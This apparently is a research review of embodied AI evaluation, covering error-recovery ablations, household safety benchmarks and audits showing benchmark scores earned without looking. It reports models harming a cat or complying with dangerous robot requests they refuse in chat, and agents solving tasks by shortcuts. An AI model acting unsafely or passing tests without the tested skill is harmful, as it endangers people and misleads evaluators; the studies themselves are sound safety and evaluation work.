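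Huang and colleagues blame most of these failures on a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. Accumulated errors are another possible cause, because many manipulation tasks need a longer series of actions. In *RoboColiseum*, a later paper on the platform, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution that only controlled experiments, not comparisons between tracks, can isolate the cause of a failure.

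All four models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. They had time to try again, but could not recover without a better grasp. In a separate trial, Astra tried to put a coin through the slot in a box but missed, leaving the coin flat on the lid. It tried repeatedly to pick the coin up and failed, so the first error had left it with a harder task than the original one.

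### Removing feedback, depth and history

Huang and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or change one component at a time. They used only GPT-6 Astra and ran each task or layout once per condition. They tested action feedback and depth on ten instruction-following tasks, and history on four layouts of a task that involves placing a block in a box.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average planning decisions | Average robot steps |
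|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, ten tasks | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
| Without action feedback | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| Without depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| Full system, four layouts | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 228.8 |
| Without history | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 355.3 |

The success rates are weak evidence. Removing feedback or depth lowered the number of successes by one out of ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The effect of removing history looks larger, but if two failures were distributed at random among the eight runs, both would be in the group without history about one time in five.

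The difference in effort is more suggestive. Without action feedback, Astra made more than twice as many planning decisions and averaged 58 minutes per task instead of 33. It still received new images and the robot's measured position, so the test was not open-loop. It lacked only the explicit report of how far each movement had missed its target. Such reports help only if the model acts on them, and some agents in ALFWorld ignore failed actions.

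In both failed runs without history, Astra picked up the block but then repeated the same actions while trying to place it. These runs took 208 and 199 minutes, compared with 84 and 47 minutes for the same layouts with history. Run times for the other two layouts changed much less, so nearly all the extra time came from the failures. This pattern is consistent with a model that can detect the current state but has no record of what it has already tried.

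Depth readings also seemed to help on a physical robot. Astra repeatedly failed to fold a towel without them and succeeded with them. According to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, the researchers changed some of the guidance at the same time, so the depth readings may not fully explain the improvement.

Agent2Act normally rejects a movement if the arm cannot reach the exact target position and angle. In another ablation, it accepted approximate movements instead. Astra then completed all ten tasks, one more than with exact movements, but needed 46.9 planning decisions per task instead of 16.7. One extra success is weak evidence that accepting approximate movements is better, but the run shows that a policy can complete tasks with imprecise movements if it can keep correcting them.

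But models need usable images to correct their errors. With missing frames, blocked lenses and image noise, Sol's score on the instruction-following tasks fell from 96% to 18%, while Opus's fell from 97% to 76%.

### Can models judge progress and completion?

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, so the repaired share r in the earlier formula is the share of errors the agent notices multiplied by the share of those it corrects. If an agent notices 60% of its errors and corrects 80% of the ones it notices, it repairs 48% of its errors overall.

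Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, tested the judgements that this requires with 240 questions based on expert demonstrations from LIBERO, 80 for each of three skills. Some questions ask for the best next action. Others show the scene at two moments and ask whether the robot has made progress towards a subgoal, such as grasping a handle. The rest show one moment and ask whether the subgoal is complete. A coding agent with access to the simulator's data drafted the questions and answers, and a human expert reviewed them.

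| Model | Next action | Progress | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5% | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 18.8% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 18.8% | 43.8% | 50.0% |

The columns are not directly comparable because progress and completion are yes-or-no questions, on which a coin toss would get 50%, whereas the next action is one of 14 options. With 80 questions, the standard error is about 5.6 points for a score near 50%. Only Astra was clearly better than a coin toss at judging progress. But it took 8.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.3 for Qwen, which limits how often a robot could use it to check its work while moving.

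The diagnostic is an image-question benchmark, so it can identify a weak skill but can't measure how much that weakness lowers the success rate on complete tasks. To measure this, Li and colleagues built a control system, also called MotorMind, in which the same VLM plans, acts and checks the results. With Qwen, it completed 66.7% of standard LIBERO tasks. The success rate fell to 36.7% when the system could no longer revise its plan after a failure, which suggests that much of its success came from recovery.

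Removing the separate check on whether each step had worked lowered the success rate slightly, to 60.0%, a difference of two of the 30 tasks. The check may have added little because Qwen's judgements were often wrong. Even in the full system, false reports of completion were a major cause of failure. They are especially damaging because nothing then prompts the policy to look for an error.

Interactive tests can also measure recovery directly by disturbing the robot during a task. On a physical arm, MotorMind put objects into a bowl or box in 98% of 60 undisturbed trials. When a person moved or replaced the objects during the task, it succeeded in 92% of 60 trials. In a similar simulated test, the target or destination moved during each of ten tasks. MotorMind completed 90% of the tasks, while two specialised VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, completed 70% and 10%. MotorMind's lead over π0.5 is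 only two tasks and could be due to chance, but GR00T's failure to adapt is unlikely to be.

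## Hazards created by the agent's own actions

A robot can complete every step of a cooking task and still leave the kitchen dangerous, for example by boiling and serving noodles but leaving the stove on. A photograph taken at the start shows no hazard because the stove is still off. The robot creates the hazard when it turns on the burner, and has to remove it once the noodles have cooked. A model may correctly answer that an unattended stove can start a fire and still fail to turn the stove off when it carries out the task.

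Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark has a question about almost the same situation. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef told to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove still on. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered that this would break its safety rules, and proposed turning off the stove first. But the instruction mentions the stove, which a robot cooking noodles has to think of unprompted.

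### How IS-Bench checks the order of events

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents deal with such hazards while they work. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, all in a physics simulator. The researchers started from an existing collection of simulated chores and asked GPT-4o to propose safety principles for the simulated homes. They dropped principles whose risks were very rare or hard to simulate, which left 30, such as turning burners off after use. GPT-4o then looked for risks already present in each chore, and the researchers added others by changing the scene, for example by placing a bottle of oil on the stove. People ran a reference plan for every task to confirm that a safe solution existed.

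Each risk has a condition that the simulator can check and a trigger, the step that makes the condition matter. If the risk is a pre-caution, the robot must meet the condition before the trigger; for example, the plate must be clean before the robot puts the apple on it. A post-caution is a condition the robot must meet after the trigger, such as turning off the stove after turning it on. About a quarter of the risks are pre-cautions. A rollout counts towards the safe success rate only if the robot completes the task and meets every triggered condition at the right time.

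The timing matters because later steps can hide earlier mistakes. If the robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate, the final state is an apple on a clean plate. A test that scores only the final state would pass this rollout, but IS-Bench fails it. A final-state test would also miss a bottle of oil that stood beside the flame until the robot moved it, though it would detect a stove that is still on. Some risks are invisible at the start. The plate may be in a closed cabinet, so the robot can see the stains only after opening it.

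The model receives images from five cameras, a list of objects and a record of its past actions. It then picks one of 18 high-level commands, such as "open" or "place on top", so poor control of the arm can't explain its failures.

### What happened when models reasoned about safety

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models with three prompts. The first only asked the model to consider hazards, the second told it to list the risks and then plan around them, and the third gave it the exact safety conditions. The table shows task success and safe success, in percent, for six of the stronger models.

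| Model | General reminder: task | Safe | Reason about risks first: task | Safe | Conditions given: task | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 52.5 | 66.2 | 58.8 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 83.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 53.8 | 33.8 | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 77.5 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4 | 32.3 | 52.2 | 28.0 | 72.1 | 42.2 |
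| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 | 27.3 | 49.1 | 29.8 | 57.1 | 45.3 |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o completed the most tasks, but only 42% of those completions were safe. The standard error of these scores is at least four points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Most failures, unlike the one in the noodle example, involved hazards that the model should have dealt with before acting. GPT-4o usually turned the stove off, and it met 81.5% of the post-cautions it triggered, but it met only 16.7% of the pre-cautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out post-cautions from the written record of its actions, which includes turning on the stove, whereas it has to study the images to work out pre-cautions. In support of this, a written description of the starting scene helped more with pre-cautions than with post-cautions.

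When models reasoned about risks, the share of triggered conditions they met rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points, but their task success rate fell by 9.4 points. The safe share of GPT-4o's completed tasks rose from 42% to 63%, but it completed so many fewer tasks that its safe success rate did not change. Gemini-2.5-pro's safe success rate rose by ten points with little loss in task success, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

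All six models did better when they were given the exact conditions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing risks, since the stronger models could usually avoid a hazard once told about it. That is plausible, but a condition such as "the stove is off" also reveals the remedy, so some of the gain may come from the models not having to work it out themselves.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) objects that IS-Bench can't test hazard detection alone because it ties the perception of danger to planning. IS-Bench does separately ask the model to name the risks before it plans, and GPT-4o named 53.3% of them. However, the model answers from the opening images, before any hidden hazard has appeared.

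### Questions about danger and requests to refuse

ASIMOV tests knowledge of danger directly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents its second version. It has 319 written scenarios based on injury records from US emergency departments, 287 generated videos, and 164 images, each paired with a rule about the robot's physical limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury and its severity, then judges how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk.

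The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the top models scored only 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the severity of the injury that might follow. They also did worse with videos than with text, by 40 points for GPT-5. When asked to point to objects that a robot could handle within its limits, models violated those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A question set can therefore reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of danger, including the consequences of actions, but it cannot test whether the model would notice the danger unprompted, because each question supplies the situation and asks about the risk.

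*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent refuses dangerous instructions. It has 750 tasks for the simulator that ALFRED uses, 450 of them hazardous. Most of the hazardous tasks involve telling the agent to do something dangerous, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on. The researchers ran GPT-4 in nine agent designs, and the best refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions. In a separate set of tasks, the same design refused 19% of the most concrete instructions and 48% of the most abstract, such as "Causing harm to property", apparently because danger was easier to recognise when the instruction named it.

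Some agents did little damage only because they were incompetent. To distinguish incompetence from caution, Yin, Pang and colleagues compared hazardous tasks with safe tasks of similar length. If an agent completes a share θ of the safe tasks it accepts and deliberately avoids a share α of the hazardous ones, it should complete θ(1 − α) of the hazardous tasks. The difference between the two success rates, θα, therefore estimates deliberate failure. For every agent design, poor planning accounted for more failures than refusal and deliberate failure combined.

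An agent should carry out a harmless request, such as one for noodles, but it could leave the stove on afterwards even if it refuses every dangerous instruction. Fifty of SafeAgentBench's tasks come closer to testing this, for example by requiring the agent to turn off a burner within two steps of turning it on. The best agent design completed 70% of these tasks safely and 11% unsafely. GPT-4 judged the written plans for these tasks, so the score does not depend on what happened in the simulator.

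### Results from 2026

The gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely persists in newer models. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies IS-Bench's approach to risks that arise because one object is on, in or near another. For example, a robot should clear whatever stands on an object before moving it. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks but only 40% safely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70% but only 39% safely. In comparison tasks without such relations, GPT-5.4 had a safe success rate of 65%. This was an average of 93% and 99% in two groups of tasks and 3% in a third, so spatial relations are not the only source of difficulty.

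*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply the same hazard rules when answering questions and when planning. Models judged 1,000 single actions as safe or unsafe, then wrote complete plans for 243 household tasks with an average of 12 potential hazards each. Both tests used only text, so misread images can't explain the results. Gemini-3-pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions, though it also rejected 23% of safe ones. With the basic planning prompt, only 37.5% of its plans avoided every hazard.

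The extra chances to make a mistake in a long plan explain little of the drop. If a model had a 0.8% chance of missing each hazard independently, a plan with 12 hazards would still be safe about 91% of the time. The prompts also differed: the one for single actions included a safety reminder, while the basic planning prompt did not. With safe examples, written guidelines and an instruction to review the plan for hazards, 84.8% of Gemini's plans were safe, and 78.2% were both safe and successful. Most of its remaining unsafe plans ended with something left in a dangerous state, such as an appliance switched on. For GPT-5-mini, adding the review instruction to the examples and guidelines cut task success from 80% to 61% and the share of plans that were both safe and successful from 53% to 48%.

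*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for current models. It tests 12 VLMs on the same scenes and instructions in two settings. In one, the model says whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, and in the other, it controls a simulated arm. In one of the 91 hazardous scenes, a cat is in the path of a microwave's door. None of the tasks in these scenes can be completed safely, so the model should refuse. The table gives percentages for nine of the models. In the remaining rollouts, the model failed without causing harm.

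| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 59.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7 | 24.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7 | 10.6 | 54.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.4 |
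| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The models' risk judgements were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-6 Luna called more of the instructions risky than Fable did, yet caused harm more than twice as often. Qwen's harm rate was low because it failed in 94% of rollouts. Part of the gap between judgement and behaviour may come from the question itself, which directs a model's attention to danger. The researchers asked this question only about hazardous instructions, so the scores don't show how often a model would call a safe instruction risky.

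The models' notes suggest that inattention is a large part of the problem. In 49% of harmful rollouts, they contained no mention of the hazard or the potential victim. Asking models to write out some reasoning before acting made almost no difference, but reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. Sometimes a model saw the danger but misjudged its own movement. Astra, for example, planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it with the door.

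*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared requests for written instructions with requests to do the same thing using a robot, without asking a leading question. Seven models refused 73% of the written requests but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot from camera images. Giving the models a list of the objects did not help, so failure to identify them can't be the whole explanation. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 runs of this task where the models complied, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text. The study used only five tasks, so it can't show how common such failures are across household work.

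Both studies use hazards that exist before the robot moves. They are strong evidence that correct answers about danger do not ensure safe action, but testing whether an agent removes hazards it has created still requires IS-Bench and its successors.

### Hazards that nobody programmed

A serious objection to all these interactive tests is that a simulator can register only the harms its developers have defined. Chang and colleagues began with 57 kinds of household hazard from safety standards and insurance surveys and kept 17. They dropped some because a robot arm could not cause them, and others because the simulator treats objects as rigid and does not model their temperature, contents or damage. The excluded hazards include gas leaks, chemical burns, burning clothes and every hygiene hazard. SafeAgentBench's simulator has no "wet" state. IS-Bench leaves out risks that are hard to simulate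 and has no other people moving around the home, so it cannot test hazards such as a child approaching the stove.

Question sets are much less restricted in the hazards they can cover. ASIMOV can include questions about any accident in the hospital records, and generated video can show events that would be too dangerous to stage. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such videos for 1,632 questions, which also cover what the robot should do next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave a fully correct response to 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the image sequences. GPT-6 Astra often recognised the risk and chose the right type of response, but its proposed handling was still inadequate in 27.1% of such cases where the task needed safety precautions. Question sets can therefore test more than recognition, although the model never has to act in a situation that its answer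 created.

Question sets also cover a limited range of hazards. Hospital records describe accidents that people have had, and *HomeSafe-Bench* argues that ASIMOV is too general to cover the ways household robots go wrong. Physical trials don't need a list of programmed hazards, because water damages electronics even if nobody anticipated it. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a researcher's request to wipe an object with a wet tissue was dangerous only because the object was a bare memory module, and GPT-6 Astra did not recognise the risk from the scene. That was a single trial, and nobody can run thousands of trials that may cause damage or injury.

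The objection weakens high scores on interactive tests much more than low ones. An agent that puts food on a dirty plate in IS-Bench has made a real mistake, even if the simulator leaves out many other hazards. But an agent that meets every condition has been shown to avoid only the listed dangers. It could move the oil away from the stove and put it beside a heater, and the rollout would still count as safe if no condition mentioned the heater.

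## Scores that can be earned without looking

A policy can also score well without using the information the test was meant to require. In the example kitchen, a model asked where the clean mug is might correctly answer "on the counter" without looking, because mugs are often there. A robot might also fetch the mug from the counter without looking for it, because the mug was there in every training example.

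Researchers can check both image-question benchmarks and interactive tests by removing or falsifying the input that a task should depend on and seeing whether the score falls. If it barely falls, the original score is not evidence that the model used that input.

### Answer priors in image questions

The simplest way to check whether a model can answer image questions without looking is to test it without the images. Its score, called a text-only baseline, is often well above chance because of answer priors, which are regularities that make some answers to a question more likely than others.

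In the original VQA dataset of 2015, the wording of a question often predicted its answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about things that were there.

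To address this, Goyal and colleagues showed workers the 24 images most similar to a question's original picture and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "Is the cupboard door open?" would then appear with an open door and with a closed one. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not solve the problem, because the wording of a question could still predict its answer. Pairing pictures has limits too, because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new picture turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

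On the rebalanced questions, a text-only model's score fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The score of the best model with images fell by nearly as much, from 60.4% to 54.2%, which suggests that this model had relied on the same priors. When both models were trained on rebalanced data instead, the gap between their scores on these questions grew from 12.8 to 14.6 points. The rebalanced dataset, presented in 2017, became VQA v2 and reduced the priors without eliminating them.

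### Recent audits of question sets

Answer priors are a problem in current datasets as well as old ones. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six widely used benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description.

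That ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, on which a coin toss gets half right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

ρ = (a_blind − c)/(a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with images, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. The correction can change the comparison between benchmarks. A small model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, which makes them look equally flawed, but the corrected figures are 27% and 66%.

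The same formula applies to MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of them correctly without images and 76.0% with them. The raw ratio is 63% and the corrected one 45%. Much of GPT-5.1's score is therefore no evidence of looking, though this does not prove that it ignores images when it has them.

GPT-5.1 usually scored higher when the researchers left out the image without mentioning it than when they told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A baseline measured by asking for guesses may therefore underestimate the score a model can get from the text alone.

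Some of these answers come from general knowledge. A model can estimate the height of a fridge without seeing it, because most fridges are about the same height. Others come from patterns in the test itself. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from two spatial benchmarks. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42.

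To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, Brown and colleagues divided each test set into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Training raised its score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Success without images on MMMU therefore probably comes from general knowledge.

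Developers should never train a model on a test's answers, but they may well train it on questions made from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by almost as much, 18.8 points, without them.

### Repairing a question set

One fix is to delete the questions that models can answer without images. Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were most predictable. For the video model with extra training, the gap between its scores with and without video then widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged, so the choice of questions mattered.

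Deleting questions can also distort a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. But if three models guessed independently among four options, this filter would remove about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³) even if every question required its image. The filter also disproportionately keeps questions whose wording misleads the models. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions when given the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

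Chance can also make a sound benchmark look flawed. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, whose designers had filtered out questions that models could answer from the text alone. A group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the questions, but chance by itself would produce such ties on about 17.0%.

A test that withholds all the images can miss questions that need only one of them. *ASTERISM* (2026) audited 32,143 multi-image questions. The text alone was enough to answer 3% of them, and a single image was enough for another 20%, so those questions did not test whether a model can combine images.

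Question sets can be hard to answer without looking. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed all three attempts on only four tasks.

### A household benchmark that a script can solve

Interactive tests can have this problem too, even though the policy has to find things and respond to what happens. ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED, is an example. An agent usually receives a list of permitted commands along with the description of what is in view. Trained agents complete about 90% of the tasks, and researchers often take this as a sign that the agents act on what they observe.

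In November 2026, Chen and Chen tested that assumption in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* with an audit called LOOKOUT. They began with a script that contains no language model. For each type of object, the script ranks the possible locations by how often they held such an object in the training games, and visits them in that order. At each location, it opens whatever is closed and checks whether the target is there. After finding the target, it follows a fixed sequence of actions for that type of task. When the task was to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, the script found the bowl in the third cabinet it checked and finished in ten steps.

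The script solved all 134 games in the "unseen" group, which ALFWorld reserves for rooms outside the training set, and 138 of the 140 in the "seen" group. The hand-written expert program supplied with ALFWorld solved only 90.3% of the unseen games, even though it has access to the hidden state. Chen and Chen describe ALFWorld as solvable in open loop. That is slightly too strong, because the script needs to know when it has reached the target. But a perfect score doesn't require checking whether actions worked or changing the plan, since the script never does either.

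The script does not need the description of the scene. The command "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears in the list of permitted commands only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A second version of the script used only this list, and it also solved all 134 unseen games.

Chen and Chen then tested six open models to find out which information they used. Four had learned ALFWorld through reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of unseen games solved by the two scripts and five of the models, with the training method in brackets. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

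| Policy | Normal | Observations emptied | Decoy list | Both | Silent failures | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script reading observations | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | – | 33.6 | – |
| Script reading the list | 100.0 | – | 18.7 | – | – | – |
| Trained 7B model (GiGPO) | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 |
| Trained 1.5B model (GiGPO) | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Trained 1.5B model (GRPO) | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
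| Trained 1.5B model (PPO) | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 34.3 |
| Untrained 7B model | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 3.0 |

Emptying the observations measures how far an agent can get using the command list without the descriptions. The trained 7B model still solved 74.6% of the games, so most of its normal score is not evidence that it uses the descriptions.

The decoy list tests whether an agent relies on the list of commands. At every location, it offers a command to take each object of the target type, so it no longer reveals where the target is. The script that relies on the list dropped to 18.7%, while the script that reads observations was unaffected. The 7B model lost only 8 points, but it fell to 23.9% when Chen and Chen also emptied the observations, so it could use either source when the other was useless.

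Chen and Chen tested which source each agent favoured by editing the description or the list at single moments in recorded games. They measured how much each edit changed the probability of the action it should affect, on a scale where 0 means that the agent ignores the edit and 1 means that it follows it. The 7B model averaged 0.50 for edits to the description and 0.25 for edits to the list. The 1.5B model, trained with the same method, averaged 0.24 for the description and 0.44 for the list.

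### Failed actions and false hints

Silent failures test whether an agent checks the effects of its actions. Each time the agent handles an object, there is a 30% chance that nothing changes and the game displays "Nothing happens." A script that never checks has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of getting through three such actions, for example taking, cleaning and placing a bowl. The script solved 33.6% of the unseen games, which is close to this estimate. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any action that produced this message, the script again solved every unseen game and needed fewer than two extra steps on average.

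The trained 7B model repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games, because it discovered the failure later, when the next command it needed was not permitted. This added 7.4 steps per game. The model mostly ignores the reports of failure, but an evaluator who saw only the success rate would conclude that it monitors its actions quite well.

The false hint names a location that does not contain the target, to test whether an agent can abandon what it was told when the scene contradicts it. The 7B model went to that location first in every unseen game, which is reasonable, since it had no grounds to distrust the hint. But its success rate fell by 26.9 points, which suggests that it often failed to resume an effective search after finding nothing there. A true hint raised its success rate to 99.3%.

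Chen and Chen acknowledge several limits. They ran each of the six models once per game, using the prompt it was trained with. Agents trained without a command list might behave differently. Decoy commands and silent failures never occur in training, so an agent may fail these tests because they are unfamiliar, even if it can read its input. They propose training a control agent on altered games to separate these explanations. The fixed search order also works unusually well in ALFWorld because objects tend to be in similar places across its rooms. All six models are small Qwen2.5 models, so the results do not show how current frontier models would behave.

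### Moving the objects in LIBERO

ALFWorld involves no physical movement, but a robot arm can also follow a routine. LIBERO's usual test repeats the training tasks with the same objects, instructions and surroundings, and changes only the starting positions, by barely visible amounts. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can therefore score well by repeating movements from its training.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of instructions, the goals and the surroundings. It tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which had scored above 90% on the original tasks. Success rates fell to nearly zero when objects were moved or the goal changed slightly, though in one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time while the other two scored zero.

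The failures suggest that the vision-language-action models (VLAs) were replaying familiar movements. When asked for a bottle of salad dressing that had been replaced with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed altogether, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It still picked up the salad dressing when the instruction was replaced with "xxx".

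*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of the same benchmark and tested ten models. The table shows the percentage success rates of four of these models under five of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Different arm pose at start | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
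| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with new wording because it learned to infer the task from the scene, so the instruction makes little difference. With a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed in one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell substantially only in the group with the longest tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and it tended to carry out the original task.

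Success fell after camera changes, by contrast, because what the policies had learned did not carry over to a new viewpoint. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, which shows that the policies did use the images. A low score after a camera change is therefore evidence of poor generalisation and does not prove that a policy ignores the images.

### General-purpose models on LIBERO-PRO

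The gap between specialised policies' scores on the original and altered tasks is much smaller than it was for the 2025 models, but it is still considerable. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that scores 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without extra training for the changes.

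General-purpose models have come close to solving LIBERO-PRO. In *Harness VLA* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 92.63% of its tasks by directing a VLA as a tool. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) then removed the VLA and let Astra control the arm itself. Astra succeeded in 786 of 800 rollouts (98.25%). The tests used altered goals and swapped object positions, the kinds of change that had made the 2025 policies fail. On the same eight groups of tasks, π0.5 averages about 11%.

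The comparison with π0.5 is uneven because Astra had notes from an earlier exploration of these tasks, including the altered versions, and could use up to 10,000 steps or 100 planning turns per rollout. The notes contained strategies and advice on recovery but no coordinates or recorded movements, so Astra could not have succeeded by replaying them and had to work out from the images where the objects were.

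Half of the 14 failures came from one task, putting a yellow and white mug in a microwave and closing the door. With swapped positions, Astra succeeded in only three of ten rollouts. When the researchers let failed rollouts continue for up to ten times the normal number of steps, four more succeeded on this task, and eight of the 14 succeeded across the whole benchmark. Because these rollouts continued from the state Astra's errors had produced, the successes are evidence of recovery as well as perception.

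### When an interactive score shows closed-loop behaviour

An interactive score is evidence of closed-loop behaviour only if a policy that ignores feedback would do badly on the same tasks. The best way to check is to run such a policy as a baseline, which could be a fixed script, a replay of recorded movements, or the model itself with its observations emptied. A text-only model plays the same role for image questions. Only the margin above the baseline is informative, and on ALFWorld the script leaves no margin.

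The policy also has to get the information it needs through the channel the benchmark is meant to test, such as a camera. Lists of permitted actions, lists of objects and error messages can all reveal what the camera should have shown. Some models complete EmbodiedBench's high-level household tasks about as well without images, which raises this concern. Such aids may be harmless in a working robot, but a score obtained with them is weaker evidence of visual ability.

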